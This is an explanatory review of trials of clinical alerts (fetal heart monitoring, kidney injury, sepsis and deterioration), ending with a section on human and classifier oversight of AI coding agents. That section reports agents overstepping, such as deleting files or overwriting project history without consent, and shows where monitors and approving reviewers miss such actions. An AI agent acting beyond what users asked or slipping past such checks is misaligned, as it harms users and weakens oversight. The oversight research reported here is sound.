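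The gap between the two comes from the meta-analysis's random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial and so gives small trials more influence. Recalculating the weights from the published counts reproduces the meta-analysis's result and gives INFANT, with 84% of the women, only about 44% of the weight. The Bulgarian trial has 1% of the women and about 23% of the weight. Weighting the trials by precision alone gives a risk ratio of 1.01. Campanile and colleagues write that INFANT drives the statistics, but under their method the two smaller trials together have more weight than INFANT.

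The Bulgarian trial found a striking difference, with acidosis in 5 of 360 babies with computer analysis and 16 of 360 without it. However, the 4.4% rate without computer analysis is about eight times the rate in the British trials. Alerts may help more where babies are at higher risk or ordinary care is weaker, or the result may be due to chance, since it rests on only 21 events. Campanile and colleagues also give the trial's size as 720 women, while Brocklehurst and colleagues give it as 220. The three trials' results differ far more than chance would usually produce. Their I² is 74%, meaning that about three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between trials. Asking why they differ is therefore more informative than averaging them, but three trials are too few to answer that question.

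### Objections to INFANT

**Staff may have learned from the alerts.** The same midwives looked after both groups, so women without alerts may have benefited too. The researchers foresaw this problem and argued that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns, so alerts would help them but training wouldn't. The trial didn't test this assumption. The differences in blood sampling and repeated yellow alerts are better evidence that staff didn't treat both groups alike. Still, no hospital in the trial went without the software, so INFANT can't rule out that the software helped both groups a little. If midwives can learn this much from seeing alerts, though, a hospital might get the same benefit from training.

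The trial began in 2010, and the software's rules came from work in the 1990s. Better software could certainly avoid mistaking the mother's heartbeat for the baby's, and it might recognise decelerations more reliably. The gain from fewer false alarms would be modest. If the software had dropped every red alert that Steer judged invalid, red alerts would have appeared in about 6% of labours instead of 11%. At most 12% of the labours with red alerts would have ended in harm, up from 7%. The harder problem is that the trace alone doesn't contain enough information to predict harm well. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funded the trial, concluded in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour does not improve outcomes* that software that analyses only the heart rate doesn't appear to be practically helpful.

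British guidelines recommend continuous monitoring only for women at higher risk, who make up about 60% of those in labour. Brocklehurst and colleagues accept that their result may not apply where hospitals monitor all women. Monitoring more low-risk women lowers the base rate, so an even smaller share of red alerts would be correct. But an alert might be more useful where one nurse watches several women's traces from a central desk, because she is more likely to miss something. INFANT can't show which effect would be larger.

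**The alerts didn't recommend treatment.** If the main problem is what staff do after they recognise an abnormal trace, software that only marks the abnormality won't solve it. Treatment recommendations, like those in the second Utrecht study of nausea after surgery, might help in labour, but a wrong one could lead to an unnecessary caesarean, which does far more harm than an unnecessary anti-sickness drug. None of the three trials tested such recommendations.

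The developer's involvement is less of a concern than usual. Keith Greene, the founder of K2 Medical Systems, and one of the company's employees were among the investigators. The company didn't learn which women were in which group until the data were final, and any bias in its favour would make a null result more convincing.

### Newer software

Developers have since taken two approaches. One gives the software more information than the trace. Fit4Labour, a research tool from the University of Oxford, combines a computer reading of the trace with risk factors such as the mother's age, diabetes and meconium. It estimates the baby's risk of death, brain injury or seizures, and shows this as a number with a green, amber or red category. Unlike INFANT's software, it relates the trace to what happened to babies, drawing on more than 147,000 traces linked to birth outcomes. It is for use at the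 start of labour, when staff decide how closely to monitor the baby and whether to speed up delivery.

Tome, Laurent and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*, tested Fit4Labour with 26 midwives and doctors at three English hospitals. Participants rated it highly, with an average of 85.8 out of 100 on a standard usability scale at the two hospitals that hadn't helped to design it. One compared it to a co-pilot. But they used it on invented cases in a quiet room, and ease of use was never the main reason to doubt fetal heart rate alerts. The researchers say its effect on outcomes still needs testing in real care.

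The other approach is to use machine learning to read the trace better. *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm* (Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues, 2026) compared a GE HealthCare algorithm with ten experienced nurses on 800 old traces from five American hospitals. Panels of specially certified nurses decided which readings to accept without knowing whether each came from a person or the algorithm. The researchers had decided in advance to call the algorithm "non-inferior" if its acceptance rate was less than 15 percentage points below the nurses' rate, allowing for uncertainty. It met this standard on every feature except the length of contractions.

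The nurses did better than the algorithm on most features, by margins too large to be chance, even though the algorithm was rated "non-inferior". They correctly identified 91% of the traces with decelerations, while the algorithm identified 74%. Missed decelerations were also the most common serious error in INFANT's software. The algorithm learned from traces that nurses had labelled, so at best it would reproduce a good nurse's reading, and INFANT suggests that this isn't enough to help babies. For the length of contractions, the panels rejected both the nurse's and the algorithm's readings in 330 of the 800 traces, so even a good nurse's reading is sometimes an uncertain target for an algorithm.

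Neither tool has yet been through a randomised trial that measured outcomes for babies, so the large trials in this field are still the two that finished recruiting in 2013 and 2014. A new one would be expensive because severe compromise is rare. It affected about 0.4% of monitored babies in the old Oxford records. At that rate, detecting a 20% reduction would take roughly 88,000 women per group, nearly four times as many as INFANT had per group.

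## Hospital alerts for sepsis, kidney injury and deterioration

Serious harm is much more common among hospital patients with sepsis or failing kidneys than among babies during labour, so trials of ward alerts are more likely to detect a benefit. The alerts usually changed how often staff took particular actions by a few percentage points, and most did not reduce deaths. Three large trials reported fewer deaths, but in two of them, SCREEN and CONCERN, the result depends heavily on how the researchers adjusted or counted the deaths.

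### Kidney alerts without a recommended treatment

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. About 15% of hospital patients get it, and because it causes no symptoms, doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. An alert therefore looks useful. In the ELAIA-1 trial, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested one on 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System (*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*).

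The software flagged a patient when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood, rose past a set limit. This is the standard definition of kidney injury, so false flags were rare. Laboratory errors caused them in 11 of the 6,030 patients.

For half the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant opened the record. These clinicians could use it to add kidney injury to the patient's list of problems or open a menu of tests, but it recommended no treatment. Ward nurses and pharmacists didn't get the pop-up. For the other half of the patients, the system still flagged them but showed no pop-up.

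The alerts changed care slightly. Doctors ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without, and recorded the diagnosis for 70.0% and 63.0% respectively. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had got worse, needed dialysis or died (risk ratio 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Unlike the fetal heart trials, ELAIA-1 was large enough to make even a 10% benefit unlikely.

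### More deaths at two hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 59 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 without alerts (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts, but the difference could be due to chance.

Wilson and colleagues suspected that doctors who saw the alert gave too much fluid, but accounting for fluids didn't explain the deaths. Neither did drugs, specialist consultations, the kind of clinician who got the alert, or the number of other alerts on the system. Their remaining explanations are speculative. The pop-up may have distracted doctors from more important care, or pushed them to act when nothing was needed. Larger hospitals may also have safeguards, such as checks on drug doses, that catch the resulting mistakes.

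Chance is another possible explanation. The researchers thought it unlikely because the P value was 0.003, meaning that a gap this large would appear about three times in 1,000 if alerts made no difference. But they grouped the hospitals by teaching status after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to split six hospitals into two groups, and trying them all would make finding a gap like this much more likely.

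However, the death rate among similar patients at these two hospitals two years earlier was also 8.6%. This suggests that the rate in the group without alerts wasn't unusually low, and that something was different about the group with alerts. Adjusting for how ill the patients were only reduced the risk ratio from 1.82 to 1.58. Harm from the alerts is a serious possibility that another trial should check.

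ELAIA-1 also shows a weakness in how researchers monitor such trials. An outside board reviewed the results four times during the trial, but only for all six hospitals combined. Overall, 8.9% of patients in each group died, so the combined results gave no sign of harm. The hospitals had also enrolled patients without asking for consent, on the assumption that an alert was very unlikely to harm anyone.

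### Naming the drugs to stop

An obvious way to improve alerts is to tell doctors what to do. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, did this in ELAIA-2. Their alert targeted three kinds of drug that may affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, a group of blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The 5,060 patients in the trial had kidney injury and were taking at least one of these kinds of drug.

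Doctors stopped at least one of the drugs within a day for 61.1% of patients with alerts and 55.9% of those without. Fewer patients with alerts got worse, needed dialysis or died (23.1% against 25.3%), but the difference could be due to chance (risk ratio 0.92, interval 0.83 to 1.01).

The results for each drug help to show why the gain was small:

| Drug | Stopped with alert | Stopped without alert | How clear the advice is |
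|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% | Guidelines strongly recommend stopping |
| Blood pressure drugs | 71% | 62% | Experts disagree |
| Proton pump inhibitors | 22% | 17% | Guidelines don't cover it |

Doctors already stopped the painkillers in most patients, so the alert made little difference there. It changed behaviour most for the blood pressure drugs, but stopping those may do as much harm as good, and patients did no better. An alert helps most when the right action is clear and staff aren't yet taking it, which may be rare in a well-run hospital.

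Patients on proton pump inhibitors had fewer bad outcomes with alerts (27%, compared with 31% without). Stopping the drug can't be the main reason, because the alerts led doctors to stop it in only five more patients out of every 100. Nearly all of those five would have had to avoid a bad outcome because they stopped the drug. The researchers estimated that stopping it accounted for about 11% of the effect. The rest may be due to chance or other changes in care.

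*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies of kidney alerts with 41,837 patients. Alerts had no clear effect on deaths (risk ratio 0.96, interval 0.89 to 1.03), and patients with alerts were more likely to get dialysis (1.16). Kidney injury got worse less often when the alert came with treatment advice (0.85, interval 0.77 to 0.93), and the advice made a significant difference in the analysis.

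That is limited support for telling doctors what to do, because only five of the studies measured whether the injury got worse. Four of the five gave advice, so ELAIA-1 is the only one to compare them with, and two of the four weren't randomised. Comparing the two Yale trials directly is also inconclusive, since the difference between their risk ratios (1.02 and 0.92) could easily be due to chance. *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients* reports a randomised trial that combined an alert with a set of recommended steps. Kidney function changed about equally in both groups, but with 200 patients the trial could have detected only a large effect.

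### Sepsis reminders

Sepsis is a better target in one respect, because its main treatment is well established and works better when started early. In one randomised trial of paged reminders about sepsis care, clinicians completed the sepsis orders for 29.6% of patients with reminders and 21.1% without, but death rates were almost identical (8.4% and 8.3%).

A smaller trial had a more encouraging result. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe a study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one American centre, in which software flagged patients and automatically notified a pharmacist. With the alert, patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Sending the alert to a pharmacist makes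 sense, since a pharmacist can prepare the drug while the doctor is with another patient. But a gain of 1.6 days from antibiotics that arrived 42 minutes sooner seems too large, and a trial of this size can easily overestimate a benefit.

### SCREEN's mortality result

SCREEN, the stepped-wedge trial in five Saudi hospitals, is the largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert. The system flagged patients silently on each ward until the ward switched to visible alerts. The trial ended in July 2021. Critical Care Reviews summarises the results for 60,055 admissions to the 43 of 45 wards that the researchers could analyse.

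The software flagged a patient who had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. On wards with alerts, nurses and doctors saw the flag, and the record system guided them through an assessment and suggested tests, fluids and antibiotics. Among flagged patients, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours when staff saw the alert, compared with 6.8% when they didn't. The share given new antibiotics during the ward stay rose from 72.2% to 80.8%.

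| Outcome | Alerts | Silent flags | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.86 (0.78 to 0.94) |
| Emergency call for a cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
| *C. difficile* bowel infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

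Nearly the same share of patients died in both groups, with slightly more deaths among those whose hospitals used alerts, and the 15% reduction appears only after adjustment. Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects that the benefit is minuscule because hospitals would have to screen 1,000 patients to prevent one death. That figure mistakenly treats the small raw difference as a benefit. The adjusted result implies one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, which would be a large benefit for a pop-up, but it is uncertain whether that result is right.

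### What the pandemic does to the adjustment

The two groups differed because most patients in the group without alerts entered the study in 2019 and early 2020, while most in the alert group entered later. On admission, 11.8% of the alert group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the other group. More of the alert group also had weakened immune systems (22.7% against 15.8%). These differences would probably have raised the death rate in the alert group, so the alerts could have had a real benefit even if death rates were equal.

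A rough calculation shows that this explanation is possible. The adjusted result implies that about 3.7% of the alert group would have died without the alerts, 0.6 percentage points more than in the other group. The share of patients with COVID-19 was 6.6 percentage points higher in the alert group. If patients with COVID-19 had a risk of death about nine percentage points higher than other patients, which is believable for hospital patients at the time, COVID-19 alone would account for the whole gap.

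The adjustment can still go wrong. Adjusting for calendar time relies on comparing wards with and without alerts in the same months, but by the last months few or no wards are without them. The researchers planned to adjust for each ward's COVID-19 status, which is cruder than adjusting for each patient's illness. They also excluded data from wards while those wards were being used as intensive care units, which may have removed more of the sickest patients from one group than from the other.

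The size of the benefit is another reason for doubt. One death prevented per 206 patients would mean about 140 deaths prevented in the alert group. If flagged patients in the two groups were otherwise similar, the alerts led staff to give new antibiotics to only about 370 more patients and early fluids to about 330 more. For the antibiotics alone to explain the benefit, about two in five of the extra courses would have had to save a life. Staff may also have treated some patients sooner or watched them more closely, which these counts don't capture, but it is hard to believe that this explains most of the benefit.

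The other outcomes were mixed. Cardiac arrest calls, new dialysis and *C. difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause, were all more common with alerts even after adjustment. The alerts may have saved some patients and harmed others through extra treatment. Alternatively, the adjustment may not have fully accounted for differences in how ill the patients were, in which case the estimated effect on deaths could also be too large or too small. SCREEN is therefore some evidence that sepsis alerts save lives, but the 15% reduction is probably an overestimate.

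### Alerts that go to someone outside the ward

Some hospitals send deterioration alerts to specialists who aren't looking after the patient, so that busy ward staff don't have to react. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested this with a rapid response team, clinicians who go to patients in trouble. The researchers set the threshold to keep the number of alerts manageable. They expected 40% of flagged patients to need intensive care, a much higher predictive value than most sepsis alerts achieve. The alerts didn't reduce transfers to intensive care or deaths, though hospital stays were slightly shorter.

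In TECTONICS, a trial at a hospital in St. Louis, experienced clinicians in a remote control room looked for surgical patients who were getting worse and advised the team in the operating room. According to *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System*, the researchers randomised 58 operating rooms each day to get this support or not. The main outcomes were death within 30 days, delirium, breathing failure and kidney injury. The trial found no benefit for patients. Someone in the operating room already watches the patient's vital signs continuously, so a second observer may have had little to add.

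The best evidence for remote review comes from a non-randomised study. Taj and colleagues describe an American system in which remote nurses reviewed hourly risk scores for patients in 19 hospitals. Among 43,949 hospital stays that triggered an alert, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower where the system was running than where it hadn't yet started. They adjusted for differences between patients, but hospitals may have improved in other ways at the same time.

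Other studies without randomisation have a worse problem. A large study of a sepsis alert called TREWS compared patients whose doctors confirmed the alert within three hours with patients whose doctors didn't. In *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues criticise this as a poor substitute for a control group. Doctors may respond faster when sepsis is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could also help the patient. Every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without one.

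### The Taiwanese ECG alert

A Taiwanese trial gives the clearest evidence that an alert can save lives. It randomised 15,965 patients and used AI to read their ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity. In the alert group, the software alerted doctors when it classified a patient as at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the other group.

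The conclusion follows from those figures without complicated adjustment. If the groups were equal in size, there were about 290 deaths with alerts and 340 without, and the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to just below 1. The benefit could therefore be anything from substantial to negligible.

Taj and colleagues note as a limitation that the benefit was concentrated in patients whom the software had classed as high-risk. But a working alert should produce this pattern, because doctors got alerts only about those patients. A benefit spread evenly across all patients would have given more reason to doubt that the alerts caused it.

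The ECG may also suit this use better than most signals. A doctor glancing at an ECG can easily miss a pattern that only software trained on many patients would connect with a high risk of death, whereas a nurse can read low blood pressure from the monitor without an alert.

### How CONCERN uses nurses' worry

CONCERN is the most striking positive trial. Its software relies mainly on records of what nurses do rather than on patients' vital signs. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may measure blood pressure every two hours when the ward's rules require it every six, or withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse is lower than usual. Doctors often don't notice these patterns in the record. The software turns them into a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly, on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. It recommends no action, and the hospitals' rules for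 getting help stayed the same.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals to either show staff the alert icon or not, and analysed 60,893 admissions. The hazard of death was more than a third lower on units with alerts (hazard ratio 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78). Patients on those units also got sepsis slightly less often (hazard ratio 0.93) and left hospital sooner, but they were 25% more likely to have an unplanned move to intensive care.

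It is reasonable to expect some benefit because the software gives doctors information that often only nurses have. The researchers say it detects deterioration up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems. But an alert would have to be extraordinarily effective to cut deaths by a third. Even a good one might prevent only 5% to 10% of deaths, according to the dilution formula used for trials of decision support.

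### Which deaths CONCERN counted

The trial's death count can omit patients who died in hospital, because the analysis followed each patient only until the first of five events: death, cardiac arrest, sepsis, an unplanned move to intensive care, or leaving hospital alive. For example, a patient who had an unplanned move to intensive care and later died there counts as a transfer.

| First event | Alerts | No alerts |
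|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 |
| Cardiac arrest | 123 | 128 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 | 377 |
| Left hospital alive | 30,754 | 25,521 |
| Total | 33,024 | 27,869 |

The rows add up to the number of admissions in each group, which confirms that each admission appears only once. More than 4,000 patients, among the sickest in the trial, had a cardiac arrest, sepsis or an unplanned transfer first. The death counts of 181 and 265 exclude those who died afterwards.

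The published version in *Nature Medicine* appears to use the same count. NEJM Journal Watch gives its death rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, which are 181 and 265 deaths divided by the number of admissions. The supplement to the published trial (Rossetti 2024, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*) explains several changes to the planned analysis but doesn't give the total number of deaths in hospital.

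This matters because alerts seem to have moved more patients to intensive care. If some of those patients died anyway, the alerts would have reduced first-event deaths without saving them. Based on the adjusted hazard ratios, the alert group had about 100 fewer first-event deaths than expected and about 100 more transfers. Extra transfers could explain part of the difference in deaths, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly every extra patient transferred would have had to die.

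Counting the missing deaths would probably shrink the benefit. If 20% of the patients in each group whose first event was an arrest, sepsis or a transfer later died in hospital, total deaths would be about 1.8% with alerts and 2.4% without, a risk ratio of 0.74 instead of the 0.58 from the raw counts. If 30% of them died in the alert group and 20% in the other, the difference would disappear.

Lee, Cato and colleagues, in *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, report that patients transferred from wards with alerts were less likely to die than those transferred from other wards. That is reassuring, but the death rate would also be lower if alerts led doctors to transfer patients who were less ill, even if the alerts saved nobody.

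Two other choices in the analysis could favour the alerts:

- **Excluded patients.** The researchers left out patients who got an order not to resuscitate, or who moved to comfort care, before any of the counted events. Many dying patients get such an order in their last days. If a red icon prompted doctors to discuss it earlier, more dying patients would drop out of the alert group. About 100 extra exclusions of this kind could produce the entire difference in deaths.
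- **Where a death counted.** The analysis assigned each event to the unit where the patient was at the time, whereas SCREEN used the first ward. There were 12 intensive care units without alerts and only nine with them. The model adjusted for being in intensive care, but a patient who got worse on a ward with alerts could still count as a death without alerts after a planned move.

The group without alerts also had slightly more long-term illness at the start. Adjusting for such differences raised the hazard ratio for sepsis from 0.82 to 0.93 but barely changed the hazard ratio for death.

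The preprint reports an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but its averages of 6.6 and 7.2 days imply about 8.6%. In CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*, David Albers, one of the researchers, describes a 12% increase in the number of people who left hospital alive. That figure matches the trial's unadjusted hazard ratio for leaving alive (1.12), which also rises when the same patients leave sooner. The share of patients who left alive without any earlier event was 93.1% with alerts and 91.6% without them.

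CONCERN may still work, and the lower rates of sepsis and death after transfer fit with that. But 0.64 shouldn't be quoted as its effect on hospital deaths. A better test would count every death, including deaths after transfer and deaths among the excluded patients, and assign each patient to the first unit they entered. The researchers have promised to share their data, so others may be able to do much of this analysis.

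### What might separate success from failure

Researchers and hospitals naturally want to know what the successful alerts have in common. The trials differ on almost everything:

| Trial | Who got the alert | What it asked for | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELAIA-1, kidney injury | Doctors and other prescribers | Record the diagnosis, consider tests | Deaths 8.9% in both groups |
| ELAIA-2, kidney injury | Clinicians | Stop certain drugs | Deaths 10.0% against 11.2%, possibly chance |
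| Paged sepsis reminders | Clinicians | Complete the sepsis orders | Deaths 8.4% against 8.3% |
| Emergency sepsis flag | Emergency staff and a pharmacist | Faster antibiotics | More days alive and out of hospital |
| SCREEN, sepsis | Nurses and doctors | Assess, test and treat | Deaths 3.2% against 3.1%, adjusted ratio 0.85 |
| Rapid response alerts | A specialist team | Check the patient | No fewer deaths |
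| TECTONICS, surgery | Remote clinicians, who advised the operating room | Follow the advice | No benefit |
| Taiwanese ECG alert | Doctors | No set treatment | Deaths 3.6% against 4.3% |
| CONCERN, deterioration | Nurses and doctors | No set action | First-event deaths 0.55% against 0.95% |

In these trials, predictive value was a poor guide to which alerts helped patients. The ELAIA-1 alert was almost always right about kidney injury but didn't help, and the rapid response alerts were far more accurate than usual but didn't prevent deaths. False alerts can ruin a system, but accurate alerts aren't enough if the information doesn't change treatment.

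Recommending a clear next action helped in the Utrecht study of sickness after surgery. Among the hospital alerts here, however, the sepsis pages prompted clinicians to place specific orders, and they placed more of them, but deaths did not fall. The largest reported effect came from CONCERN, which did not recommend a particular action.

Lead time is more promising, because CONCERN and the ECG alert are designed to find patients before they are obviously ill, whereas the ELAIA alerts went out only after the kidneys were injured. SCREEN doesn't fit this pattern, since its alert relied on signs such as low blood pressure and confusion, which appear fairly late in sepsis. An earlier warning also doesn't help if the doctor wouldn't have treated the patient differently at that point.

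SCREEN and CONCERN told nurses as well as doctors, unlike ELAIA-1, and both trained staff thoroughly. In ELAIA-1, the Yale hospitals held talks about kidney injury and the alert but didn't suggest how to treat it. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI alerts and advice, searching up to the end of May 2026. They conclude that benefit seems to depend as much on who gets the alert and what they do as on the software's accuracy. That is plausible, but the newest of the nine studies is from 2025, and three of the four that reported fewer deaths weren't randomised. SCREEN isn't in the review because its flag follows a fixed rule, and CONCERN isn't in it either.

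Nine trials can't really settle which of five features matters. A feature that is unrelated to success, and as likely to be present as absent in any trial, would still sort at least eight of the nine trials correctly about 4% of the time. With five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is roughly 18%. The true risk of being misled is higher, because people choose the features after seeing the results and can argue about which trials succeeded.

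Trial design predicts which trials found a benefit about as well as any feature of the alerts. ELAIA-1, ELAIA-2 and the rapid response trial randomised individual patients, and none found a clear reduction in deaths. SCREEN and CONCERN randomised wards, used elaborate statistical models to account for patients who moved between wards, and reported large reductions. The models may have produced the apparent benefit, or randomising patients may hide a real one by letting control patients benefit too. The Yale researchers looked for the second effect and found no sign that the effect of alerts faded as doctors saw more of them. The Taiwanese trial is the main reason to think that a benefit can also appear without such models.

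Hospitals could answer the question much faster by varying one feature at a time. A hospital that already uses a sepsis alert could randomise wards to send it either to doctors only or to doctors and nurses, with the same software and threshold. Staff might object less to this than to switching the alert off, since every ward would still have one.

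## How well people review the actions of AI agents

Like nurses on a ward, people who oversee AI agents have to notice rare dangers among events that are almost all harmless. Without help, they do this badly, and in the largest experiment they stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands. Software that helps people read an AI's work has improved their judgement in some experiments and misled them in others. None of the experiments below compared reviewers who saw an AI monitor's verdict on an agent's action with reviewers who didn't, which would be the most direct test of whether such help works.

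### What there is to review

A single instruction can lead an agent to take dozens of steps, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. A person can check each action when the agent asks permission, or check the finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that these are separate jobs, because an action can have effects that never appear in the finished code. For example, an agent could delete someone's files while writing a program that works perfectly.

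Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, about how they oversee coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent while it worked. They also took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed a plan that looked sound and treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The researchers relied on the developers' own accounts and didn't watch them work.

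People who approve an agent's actions one at a time often have little information about them. Most approval prompts show a raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Someone who approves running a script also approves whatever code is inside it, which the command doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

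### Anthropic's test of permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users for permission by default before it ran commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that the company ran before it changed the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company running the study recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

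Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. About 17% of testers who saw it early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, an AI monitor that can block an agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they are willing to push back when they have something substantial to judge. Plans are also easier to disagree with, because a user may reject a safe one that isn't what they wanted. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

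Anthropic did not report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so their d′ is unknown. If they rejected 3%, as real users do, their d′ would be about 0.8, close to that of the clinicians who read fetal heart traces. On that assumption, the testers had some ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones but were very reluctant to reject commands. Someone with the same d′ who rejected a fifth of harmless commands would catch nearly half of the dangerous ones, but would constantly interrupt their own work.

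The testers would also have added almost nothing to the classifier. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that it let through (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%), so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people too. If either one could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

### What the Anthropic test leaves open

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interrupting anyone. The testers worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything they cared about, which may have made them careless. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from a mistake. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the testers, because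 people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

There is also some evidence from real use. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. This comparison is much weaker than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and people doing risky work may prefer to approve each step. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they could mislead if the safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other.

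More importantly for decision support, Anthropic compared people alone with software alone. No tester saw the classifier's verdict, so the experiment can't show whether a warning would have helped. A tester who rejected 14% of dangerous commands unaided might well have rejected most of them after a warning. But the warnings might also have been wrong so often that people started to ignore them.

The classifier makes few false alarms. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reports that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would flag about nine of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A user who saw only the flagged actions would get 49 prompts instead of 10,000, and nearly one in five would be for a dangerous action. Most sepsis alerts have a lower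 predictive value and are far more numerous.

Claude Code doesn't use the classifier this way, though. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier mostly replaces the reviewer's judgement, so it goes beyond decision support.

A person might add more in real work than in the experiment, because they know what they meant. In the earlier post, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not want it to overwrite the project's history. An attentive user can tell at a glance whether they wanted that.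 Anthropic wrote that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and in August it still recommended that people review important production changes themselves.

### Checking finished work

Reviewers who check an agent's finished work have more time and more evidence, but they also miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem, and in the remaining two it had a fault that the checks didn't detect. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

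Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The time they spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the fault, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they had and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they hadn't.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often what they did couldn't have revealed the fault in the agent's code. In one task, the agent wrote a billing program that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't see what it meant.

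Alerts from the automatic checks were reliable, but participants too readily took the absence of an alert to mean that the code was fine, which is a form of omission error. Visible failures also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults (50%) when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so this result is only suggestive.

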